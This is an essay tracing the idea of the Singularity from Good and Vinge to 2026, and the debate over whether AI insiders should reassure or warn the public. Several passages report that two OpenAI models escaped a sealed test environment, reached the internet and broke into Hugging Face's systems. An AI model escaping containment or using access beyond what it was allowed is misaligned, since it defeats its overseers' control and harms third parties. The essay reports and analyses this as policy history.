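# Private talk of the Singularity in the technology industry, and the fear of public panic

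## What the Singularity means and who was discussing it before the public was

The Singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world too fast for people to foresee what follows. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed a similar idea since the 1950s. Several companies are now trying to build such machines, and their leaders use the word in interviews. People in the industry have argued for years about whether those who build computers kept their expectations to themselves for too long, and whether a frightened public would turn against useful technology. People on both sides use the same few terms loosely.

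### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person. Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid chain of improvement set off by a machine that can design better machines. The Singularity is the moment in history after which people can no longer predict what will happen.

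AGI might arrive and stay near the human level for decades without becoming superintelligent. Even if superintelligence followed, it might come slowly enough for forecasters to keep up with it, and then there would be no Singularity in the sense used here.

The argument that connects the terms comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

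Whether there is an explosion depends on how quickly each generation can produce the next, which Good's argument leaves open. Suppose the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total would then stay below four years, however many generations were added. If improvements instead got harder to find, so that each redesign took twice as long as the last, five generations would take 62 years. Good's premises are the same in both cases.

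The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the Singularity its usual meaning in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He called it a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He listed four ways of getting there, only some of which are AI projects: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up, interfaces so close that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs from a human mind as a human's differs from a dog's. He also described how the Singularity might fail to happen. If nobody managed to automate hardware design, hardware progress would level off, and the world would have extremely powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

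Later speakers used the word more broadly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined the Singularity by the pace of technological change and its effect on human life. Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, described it as mostly gradual, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) that "the singularity happens bit by bit". By November 2026 Elon Musk was applying the word to a claimed safety improvement in driving software, if a news item copied to a web forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026) is accurate.

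AGI is also defined in different ways. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind and expects one in two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with The Wall Street Journal. His proposed test is to give an AI only the science from before 1901 and see whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 results unaided. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, described that test for the Chinese outlet QbitAI and remarked that the AGI next door had already arrived the month before. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may not be a single mind. They expect societies of AI agents whose joint abilities exceed those of any one model.

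A listener learns little from a statement that AGI is near, or that the Singularity has begun, unless the speaker says which meaning they intend. An insider accused of secrecy may have spoken frankly but used a word in one sense while the public understood it in another.

### The idea in print, 1863 to 2026

Fear of machines taking over is older than the computer. The timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who warned in 1863 that machines would hold supremacy over the world and recommended destroying them all. It also includes Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control.

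The word "singularity" reached print in 1958 in an account of a private conversation. In a tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled their talk about ever faster technological progress, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge quotes the passage and adds that von Neumann was apparently thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

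Good's paper also began as talk among specialists. His note on its origins, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, traces it to a conference at a neuropsychiatric institute in Los Angeles in October 1962 and a meeting of electrical engineers in January 1963. It was published in *Advances in Computers*, a specialist series. Good opened by saying that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough" to explain to them how to control it. That condition tends to be left out. The version of the passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* stops just before it, so readers there miss the condition even though nobody kept it secret.

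According to lukeprog, Good wrote in 1970 that he hoped people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association for the purpose. He published this, so he probably didn't want to keep the matter within the profession.

Vinge took the idea to a wider readership. He cites his January 1983 column in *Omni*, a popular magazine of science and science fiction, and a 1981 novella. *The singularity is here, again*, a 2023 Axios news article, mistakenly dates his first writing on the subject to 1993. In *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press, 1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec explained why intelligent machines threaten human existence and why he thought there was little choice but to build them.

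In August 1992 Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of supercomputers, also held a closed three-day workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". The participants broadly agreed that minds can exist on non-biological hardware. Most thought that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. One minority believed that the largest machines of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of it, and another suspected that they were as much as ten billion times too weak. The account survives because a participant told Vinge, who included it in his essay the following year.

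A stronger example of private talk is the Extropians mailing list, which started in 1991 and drew enthusiasts for life extension, AI and other radical technologies. According to lukeprog, it hosted hundreds of discussions, including some of ideas that writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed in public. The subscribers had agreed to keep the early years private, but it is unclear for how long. At first lukeprog said the agreement ended in 1998, but he conceded that he probably had the year wrong after a reader found open archives from 1996. He doesn't say why the subscribers made the agreement, and ordinary courtesy among correspondents would explain it as well as fear of the public would.

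Vinge delivered his 1993 essay at a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre, and *Whole Earth Review* published a version that winter. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, though he expected its critics to get better press for a while. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his own warning in *Wired* in 2000. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* followed in 2005 and became a best-seller.

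The next year, supporters of the idea hired an auditorium at Stanford University for the first Singularity Summit. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropians' successor list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, invited the public to attend for free and gave telephone numbers for journalists. At the summit, Kurzweil forecast that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, which assesses whether a machine can be mistaken for a human in conversation. An event listing by michaelroyames (2006) put the seating at around 1,800. The speakers included Bostrom, the investor Peter Thiel, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory and at least one open critic of the project, the environmental writer Bill McKibben.

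Three days before the event, Hibbard (2006), in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, complained that no speaker on the programme would argue for government regulation of intelligent machines. He thought such regulation would need a broad public movement behind it, like the environmental and consumer safety movements. The organisers were discussing the subject openly, but in his view they had left out the people who might have turned it into a public question.

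The Summits continued until 2012, and the speaker lists give some idea of who was paying attention. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page by the research institute that co-founded the event, lists Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher at Google, in 2007, and Intel's chief technology officer and an IBM researcher in 2008. In 2010 it lists Hassabis on "a new approach to AGI" and Shane Legg on measuring intelligence; the two founded DeepMind that year. Speakers did not necessarily believe in the Singularity, and some came to disagree. MIRI posted recordings of most of the talks, but attending in person had become expensive. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended the 2009 meeting in New York, that a weekend ticket cost $498, and that Thiel had given the organisers over $100,000.

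That same year, while a panel of the main professional society for AI was considering similar fears, a new school called Singularity University rented space at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. It planned a nine-week course for graduates, a ten-day one for managers and a three-day one for chief executives. Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) traced the plan to Kurzweil's book and reported it before the official announcement, which it expected at TED, an invitation-only conference. NASA (2009) first named the centre's director among the school's founders, then clarified that neither he nor any other NASA employee helped run it.

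Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gave the subject a more academic treatment. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for *Futures*, judged it much clearer and more rigorous than earlier work. Doubt persisted, and in 2023 Axios reported that Silicon Valley was "obsessing" over the Singularity but itself rated the threat as minimal.

Chief executives later took up the word from futurists. In a June 2025 essay, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started" and described the use of AI in AI research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", or an early form of AI that improves itself. He went further in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed environment during a test, reached the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman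 told a podcast that "we're now, like, in the singularity", the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way". Musk wrote much the same on his social network X.

In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, the industry analyst Brian Jackson disagreed. He argued that an AI would have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the defence news site Defense One that by November experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research.

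The idea was never secret during these decades. Someone with access to a good library could have read Good in 1965, and anyone who bought *Omni* in 1983 could have read Vinge. But a specialist series, a science fiction magazine and a $498 conference reach people who are already interested, and none of them obliges a legislature or a newspaper editor to respond. It is more useful to ask who took the idea seriously, where they discussed it, and whether they said the same thing in public.

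### Two claims, and two kinds of public reaction

People who complain that the industry kept quiet usually mean that insiders discussed these risks privately while public debate lagged. The private-public gap is the difference between what insiders say among themselves and what they tell the public, or what the public takes in. Letters, minutes, court exhibits and dates can confirm or refute the claim that such a gap existed. Altman's lunch-table conversation is a small piece of evidence for it, though by his own account nobody there was being serious.

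People who defend discretion claim that telling the public would cause a backlash against beneficial technologies. Testing that prediction requires the history of other technologies and research on how people respond to warnings, since old letters cannot settle it. The prediction is separate from the claim that insiders concealed their views. Insiders might have kept quiet out of embarrassment or commercial caution, with no thought of a backlash, and a warning might provoke one even if nobody had ever concealed anything. It is also unclear how much a backlash could achieve. Vinge argued that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the Singularity, because the competitive advantage is so great that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

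The practical claim also tends to confuse panic with backlash. Panic here means sudden fear that makes people act against their own interest. Backlash means organised or political opposition to a technology, whether well or badly founded. The Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 led to both. In Chinese cities, panicked shoppers bought up iodised salt, often at inflated prices, in the false belief that it would protect them from radiation. In Germany, the accident caused a backlash. Large crowds demonstrated against nuclear power, and within four months parliament voted to close every nuclear power station by 2022. People still argue over whether the backlash was wise, but the demonstrators understood what they were demanding.

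Journalists rarely observe the difference. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the Hugging Face break-in "sparked panic" among people who fear advanced AI, but the article describes worried people and nobody harming their own interests. The movement that Hibbard wanted in 2006 would have been a backlash if it had turned against AI, even if its members were calm. Anyone who argues for silence on the grounds that the public would panic needs evidence of people behaving like the salt buyers. If the concern is backlash, they have to show that the opposition would be mistaken, since a public that rejects a dangerous product for good reasons has done nothing wrong.

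There are four competing views on this. The reassurance view is that people should play down talk of extreme AI risk because it could turn the public against useful technology. The disclosure view is that insiders should tell the public early and plainly what they expect and fear. The disbelief view is that insiders hid little, and public debate lagged because people did not take the idea seriously. The promotion view is that companies talk of extreme AI risk to win investment, attention or favourable rules. Some observers meant roughly this when they called the Hugging Face episode a marketing stunt. Reassurance and disclosure are advice about what to say, while disbelief and promotion are explanations of what people did say, so the same person can consistently believe that the industry hid little in 1993, exaggerates for profit in 2026, and ought to publish more of what it knows.

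## The case for reassuring the public

People who want to play down talk of extreme AI risk usually argue that such talk has harmful consequences. They believe that a catastrophe caused by superintelligent machines is unlikely, or at least a long way off. They also think the public overrates dangers that are easy to picture, so talk of catastrophe frightens people more than the evidence warrants. On this view, frightened voters and politicians make bad rules and drive away investment. Useful technology then arrives late or never, including some that would have prevented deaths. If all of this is right, scientists who talk carelessly about doom do harm, even if they mean what they say.

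An expert who thinks the danger is remote can honestly reassure the public. Reassurance would be dishonest if experts privately feared the worst, so it matters what they said to each other. A panel of AI researchers that studied the question in 2008 and 2009 left some record of its private discussions.

### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, commissioned the panel in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He explained why in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He said technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. As such voices grew louder, he felt that computer scientists would sooner or later have to make a statement.

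The terms of reference, which are still on AAAI's website, cite Good and Vinge. The panel's task was to consider machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, respond to concerns about losing control of them, and address "the myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties. Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University, chaired the 25-member panel.

The members divided the work among three subgroups. David McAllester's subgroup covered long-term fears about the pace of AI and the loss of control. Milind Tambe's covered nearer-term disruption, including threats to privacy and criminal uses of AI. David Waltz's covered ethical and legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly and unforeseen damage.

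After several months of email and telephone calls, they met in private at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Sources differ on the dates. AAAI's caption to the group photograph, which names nineteen people, gives 21–22 February 2009, while *The New York Times* gave 25 February. AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the first report of a Stanford University study that grew out of the panel, describes a three-day meeting. AAAI's dates are probably right, because it organised the event.

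Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, the technique of moving genes between organisms. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) acknowledged the symbolism but thought the comparison limited. The biologists had halted some experiments and urgently needed to decide what to do next, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

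The panel reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion and was sceptical overall of that idea, of a "coming singularity" and of a large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to teach outsiders about the benefits of AI and turn their attention to problems they could act on sooner.

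Some panelists also recommended research to define an intelligence explosion properly, which the chairs expected would give a better idea of how likely one was. Yet the subgroup wanted to tell the public that the likelihood was low before anyone had done this research.

The members seem to have been sceptical in private too. In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk about five years later, Selman recalled a general feeling that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field, and the panel found them too alarmist. By the time of the talk, Selman was urging colleagues to take the subject more seriously, so he had no reputation for calm to protect. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil were "far off in their predictions". He left wanting to speak out more, especially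 about the collection of data on people's private lives.

The panel was not unanimous, however. The slide presentation *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016) listed "differences" over the rise of superintelligence among the panel's findings. McAllester had doubts about his own subgroup's advice. When a correspondent asked what had become of the promised explanation, he replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss an AI chain reaction in the next few decades. He added that he was trying his hardest to make it happen. Readers told of "overall skepticism" in 2009 would not have guessed this. The gap between private and public views was small, though, and committees often smooth over disagreement without meaning to hide anything.

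### How the panel's confidence aged

The New York Times expected a report from the conference later in 2009. The chairs published their interim report that August, and it described the scientists' comfort but gave little of the reasoning behind it. The final report had not appeared when a book on the Singularity reprinted the interim one as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. AAAI's page on the panel still has only the chairs' report, the slides from a 2009 briefing and a link to the newspaper story.

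The book's editors printed two comments after the report. Vinge agreed with the panel on several points and did not ask for more alarm. He wrote that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness for help", because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. But the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel thought the report reflected the field's disappointment at having had no breakthrough, and he warned that one might come fairly soon. He said that dismissing the more extreme scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He cited deep learning, which uses many-layered networks loosely inspired by the brain, as one promising new line of work.

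According to Selman's slides, researchers had then got machines to see and hear with some success, after more than fifty years of trying. They had built earlier planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that somebody would supply this information, and those programs could now use it. Much of the improvement came from deep learning. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but it had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had given up on it. Selman noted that nobody had predicted the advance. A "good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds and now thought progress was accelerating dramatically, although they disagreed about what to do. In The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018), Selman said of the systems he and his colleagues were building that "we cannot understand their impact".

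The experts' comfort lasted about five years, until their own field advanced in ways they had not foreseen. This weakens the claim that extreme outcomes are unlikely or distant, at least where the claim rests on how comfortable experts feel. A defender can reply that scientists ought to change their minds when the evidence changes, and that the panel gave a fair reading of the AI of 2009. That reply defends the panel well, but it is a weaker defence of reassurance as a policy, because anyone the panel had reassured in 2009 needed to hear by 2014 that the experts were no longer so sure.

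### Fear, rules and the cost of delay

The panel said little about what public fear might do. Two reports in 2016 made that argument more fully.

Horvitz proposed a hundred-year programme of AI studies to Stanford in early 2014, and the university accepted. In his framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he asked how anxiety about losing control of machines might slow or shut down research that would otherwise help people. He also wrote that anxieties need an answer even when they are unwarranted. Researchers might show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or find ways to make them less likely.

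The first AI100 report, written by seventeen people under the computer scientist Peter Stone and published in September 2016, found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It said superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. It warned of a backlash rather than panic. Misunderstanding of AI, it said, "could fuel opposition to technologies that could benefit everyone", especially against a background of scare-mongering, and this would be a tragic mistake.

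The report is not an independent second opinion, because five of its seventeen authors had served on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven members of the committee that oversaw them.

Three months earlier, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank in Washington, had published a blunter version by its president. Atkinson (2016), in *“It’s Going to Kill Us!” and Other Myths About the Future*, tried to debunk five beliefs: that AI will destroy most jobs, make people stupid, end privacy, enable bias and abuse, and perhaps exterminate humanity. On the last, he wrote that people would be lucky if machines became "smart enough to make us a sandwich". He doubted that engineers could build a machine with human-level intelligence, and argued that even if they could, they would do so only if it was largely safe. This argument assumes that developers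 can tell in advance what is safe and will wait until they know. The Hugging Face break-in showed that even OpenAI can misjudge whether a system is contained.

Atkinson called the mood a "techno-panic", although he was mostly describing critics, journalists and politicians who might restrict AI. He asked governments to assume that AI would be fundamentally good and to address risks "if and when they arise". That advice suits harms that people can notice and repair, such as a biased lending program, but it suits extinction poorly because nobody would be left to respond. Atkinson would presumably answer that extinction is too remote to plan for, so his argument again depends on extreme outcomes being unlikely.

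Self-driving cars show why someone might think the public overrates vivid dangers. AI100 expected accidents involving these cars to attract more attention than other car accidents, even if they were less common. Suppose self-driving cars halved a country's road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000. Reporters could film every fatal crash that still happened, but nobody could identify the 20,000 people who would otherwise have died. A government that followed public feeling might ban the cars even though they were safer.

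This argument is harder to extend to superintelligence because, unlike car crashes, an AI takeover has never happened. People may underrate such a danger as easily as they overrate one they see on the news. McAllester's subgroup thought that films and novels gave the public the frightening pictures that real events had not, but a danger familiar from films can also seem too silly to worry about. If the public does have a distorted picture, saying less does not correct it. To build trust, AI100 itself suggested explaining AI decisions to users and helping to manage their expectations.

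Fear could also lead to bad rules. The AI100 report argued that trying to regulate AI in general would be misguided, because its risks differ so much between uses. Officials without technical knowledge might forbid something valuable, or they might just as easily take the industry's word and approve something dangerous. The remedy for both mistakes is a better-informed government. The report also cited a comparison of privacy rules in the United States and four European countries. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had encouraged companies to do the minimum needed to avoid fines. Companies took more responsibility for privacy in the United States and Germany, which had combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement. Openness helped because it allowed campaigners and journalists to put pressure on companies. The comparison supports the complaint about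 badly designed rules, but it gives companies no reason to tell the public less.

A defender of reassurance could answer that legislators in a hurry are unlikely to choose the better kind of rule. Lost investment is also a real worry. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, notes that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November. But those voters may have been worried about electricity and water, which the building boom is straining, rather than superintelligence. Even where fear of superintelligence is the cause, it may not justify experts in playing the danger down. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 meeting, thought that scientists should talk to the public before opposition hardened, as it had over genetically modified food.

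The claim about lost lives is morally the most serious. Horvitz wrote in 2014 that hospitals and other institutions were slow to adopt AI methods that already worked, and that the delays caused unnecessary deaths. Atkinson added slower income growth and slower progress on health and the environment. But in his 2016 slides, Horvitz blamed "regulatory, professional, and commercial obstacles" for holding back AI in health care. The deaths show that delay is harmful, but they are not evidence that talk of superintelligence caused it.

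Even if alarm did cause a delay, reassurance might not save more lives overall. If alarm held back for five years a medical system that would have saved 10,000 lives a year, 50,000 lives would be lost. But if it also made developers more careful, it could reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. A reduction of 1 in 160,000 would save as many lives on average as the delay had lost. The lives lost to delay are therefore a decisive argument for reassurance only if extreme outcomes are extraordinarily unlikely or if warnings do almost nothing to prevent them.

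Defenders reply that nobody can measure such a small probability, and that once eight billion lives are included in the calculation, an invented probability will justify nearly any precaution. They add that warnings might make things worse. The AI100 report argued that fear and suspicion could drive AI development underground and impede work on making it safe, and Vinge had objected to laws against the Singularity on similar grounds. If they were right, alarming the public would make it less safe. The dispute would then depend on how developers and governments respond to pressure, and the history of other technologies is better evidence of that than a probability calculation.

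### Who makes the case in 2026

AI100's own third report, from November 2026, is less reassuring. It concludes that AI risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", according to Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. It also says that even five years ago few people predicted where AI would be now, and that the public has had little say in how companies develop and use it. The 2016 report found no "general purpose" AI, but by 2026 the chair, Michael Wooldridge, was describing such tools as an everyday reality.

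Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, is now the most prominent person making the case for reassurance. Nvidia supplies much of the AI industry with chips and is the world's most valuable company. In July 2026, Huang said that the warnings had done their job and that some AI leaders were now frightening Americans with predictions about unemployment (The News International, *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public*, 2026). He was harsher in September, when he told CBS there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030 and called the "doomsday narratives" irresponsible (Hong, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, 2026). The same week he called predictions of doom "hurtful" (Scribner, *Enough predictions*, 2026) and fears of existential threats a "distraction" (Ruberry, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*, 2026).

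Huang told CBS that concerns about AI safety are legitimate, that companies should put engineers to work on safety and verification, and that they should not go "faster than we should". He wants courts and regulators to hold companies to existing law before legislators write new rules for AI. His ally President Donald Trump has rejected calls for more AI regulation. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying* reports that Huang congratulated Trump for not being taken in.

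Huang also accuses those who give the warnings of hidden motives. He told CBS that companies calling for regulation really want relief from existing laws. This accusation combines a form of the promotion view with the reassurance view. It might be true of some companies, but it doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

Huang's 0% is a much stronger claim than the panel's "low likelihood", and it covers a very short period. Someone could agree with him about 2030 and still be very worried about 2035. He may be right, but Nvidia would probably lose sales if AI companies slowed down, so his confidence is weaker evidence than the judgement of researchers who had reviewed the arguments together, and even their judgement did not last. In 2009 the warnings came from outside the field, and AI researchers reassured the public. Now the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers,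 are among those giving the warnings, while their chip supplier tells the public not to worry.

### Other reasons for keeping quiet

Insiders might keep quiet because they fear a public backlash, because a criminal or a hostile government could misuse what they know, or because a rival could profit from it. People who accuse the industry of secrecy and people who defend it often fail to distinguish these reasons.

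A company's reason for secrecy affects what it withholds. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model can break into hospital computers. If it fears misuse, it has reason to keep the method secret, but it can warn the hospitals and usually tell the public that the danger exists. If it fears competitors, it will hide how it trained the model and perhaps how far ahead it is. If it fears a backlash, it will want to hide the danger itself, because that is what would upset people. A company worried about misuse or rivals can still brief a government in confidence, but one that fears new regulation has a reason not to.

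The AAAI panel publicly expressed concern about misuse. Its members imagined malicious software that could learn about people from many sources, reason about them over long periods and act against them in secret. They knew of no such attacks, but recommended research on defences before any occurred. The New York Times reported that some AI research might need a high-security laboratory. The panel wanted to play down the Singularity because most of its members thought it unlikely, not because they feared that discussing it would encourage misuse.

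Rivalry can silence governments as well as companies. Hong quotes Trump as writing "Whoever wins AI, WINS" and promising not to stifle the technology while the United States leads China. A government that thinks this way may not want to publicise risks if doing so could slow its own companies, even if it doesn't fear public panic. A company may also have mixed motives. It may honestly believe that publishing a discovery would help criminals, and also be relieved that staying silent spares it a hearing in Congress. Outsiders can look for evidence of which reason weighed more by finding out whether the company told the officials who could have kept the secret.

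## The case for telling the public early

Supporters of the disclosure view give three reasons. People are entitled to a say over risks that others impose on them. Outsiders can catch mistakes that insiders miss. Opposition hardens when the public finds out late, so even someone who only wants a technology to succeed should talk about its dangers early. Each reason can stand without the others. People would be entitled to a say even if they had nothing useful to add, and a company that didn't accept that they were entitled to one might still want outsiders to find its mistakes.

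### Bill Joy's warning

In the autumn of 1998 Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems was in a hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Ray Kurzweil joined them. Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel earlier that day. Kurzweil thought that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle objected that robots could not be conscious. Joy had always taken such talk for science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book. Joy read it and felt sure that it understated the dangers. He then flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, co-founder of Thinking Machines, who told him that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

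Joy (2000) published his worries in *Wired*, in an article titled *Why the future doesn't need us*. He argued that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two respects. Their products might copy themselves, and a small group could misuse them without rare materials or a large factory. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research behind them. He cited the United States as a precedent because it had abandoned biological weapons without waiting for other countries. He knew that enforcement would be harder when private companies did the work. It would require inspections, and scientists willing to blow the whistle despite the personal consequences. AI company employees addressed whistleblowing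 in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

Joy also complained about his colleagues. "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers," he wrote, and many people who knew of the dangers seemed "strangely silent". When he pressed them, they said experts had already written about it all. Joy asked whether any of that writing had reached the public.

Joy's story is weak evidence of concealment, because Kurzweil was about to publish the book and Hans Moravec had already put similar ideas in print. Joy himself had raised the ethics of nanotechnology at a conference in 1989, then turned to other work after physicists convinced him it would not arrive soon. Some of his silent colleagues may have had the same doubts.

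John Seely Brown, chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, replied to Joy within weeks. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000), they accused him of tunnel vision, saying he saw the technology coming but overlooked the courts, regulators, markets and protest movements that would act on it. Futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear generator in every home, but environmentalists, worried neighbours and governments drastically slowed the spread of nuclear power. Brown and Duguid also thought futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial.

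Brown and Duguid did not think Joy should have kept quiet. They compared him with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation, and H. G. Wells, who feared that technology would crush society. In their view, both men had helped to prevent what they predicted, because a society that has been warned can act. A year later, in *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they still called it vital to recognise the problems, though they worried about threats "looming out of proportion". Their main objection to Joy is a good argument for disclosure, because courts and protesters can slow a dangerous technology only if somebody tells them about it. But Brown and Duguid never asked whether slowing nuclear power had been a good thing, and the answer matters to the case for reassuring the public instead.

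### A say over the risk

Joy's best example of people who had no say is the first atomic test, in New Mexico in July 1945. The physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. According to Joy, a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and the physicist Edward Teller later ruled out the danger altogether. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so the calculated risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. A few scientists and officials accepted that risk for everyone. They may have been right to go ahead, but many of the people affected did not know about the decision.

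Katja Grace (2022), who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, applied the same principle to her own field in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that AI researchers "do not have a moral right to endanger the world". By her account, the median researcher in such surveys put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at 5 to 10%. Even 5% is more than 16,000 times the risk that Joy reports for the atomic test.

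The US government had an excuse for secrecy in 1945, since a public debate would have told Japan about the bomb. Companies in peacetime have a weaker excuse, although rivalry with China gives them a similar one. A harder objection is that delaying AI carries risks too. A patient with an incurable disease might reasonably demand a say before frightened voters put off the AI that could find a cure. Nor can everyone have a veto, since no airline could operate if each person exposed to the risk could forbid it. The claim to a say therefore supports giving the facts to people who can decide on behalf of everyone, such as a legislature, while they can still affect the outcome. It doesn't favour either stopping AI or continuing with it.

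When many experts put the risk at one in twenty and others sincerely believe it is zero, the public would want to know about the disagreement. Those who believe the risk is zero may feel they have nothing to disclose, but that would be a fair answer only if their colleagues agreed.

### Whether outsiders catch mistakes

Joy expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative within a decade. He also thought the breakthrough needed for "assemblers", machines that could build almost anything molecule by molecule, was quite likely within twenty years. Neither happened. His critics Brown and Duguid, who had worked with two of the main proponents of nanotechnology, had correctly pointed out that no one had a detailed route from computer simulations to working devices.

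They were much less accurate about AI. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the common sense or language of a five-year-old. Joy's date of 2030 for intelligent machines now looks far more accurate. Publishing his essay exposed a real mistake in it but also led to a reassuring claim that was wrong, and a reader in 2000 would have struggled to tell the valid criticism from the false reassurance.

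Insiders sometimes find their own mistakes. Yudkowsky and two others founded the research institute MIRI in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky then looked into the problem and decided he had been completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute was working on how to make such an AI safe. But MIRI had no product to sell. A company that has spent billions on an idea finds it more painful to learn that the idea is mistaken, and has more need of critics who would lose nothing by saying so.

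Critics also need a specific claim to check. Economists and engineers can test a forecast that gives a number and a date, but they can do little if an executive says only that AI may be dangerous.

### Amodei on "sugar-coating"

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" what was coming. He said the makers of the technology had "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Asked for solutions, he said that "the first step is warn". He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from each use of a model.

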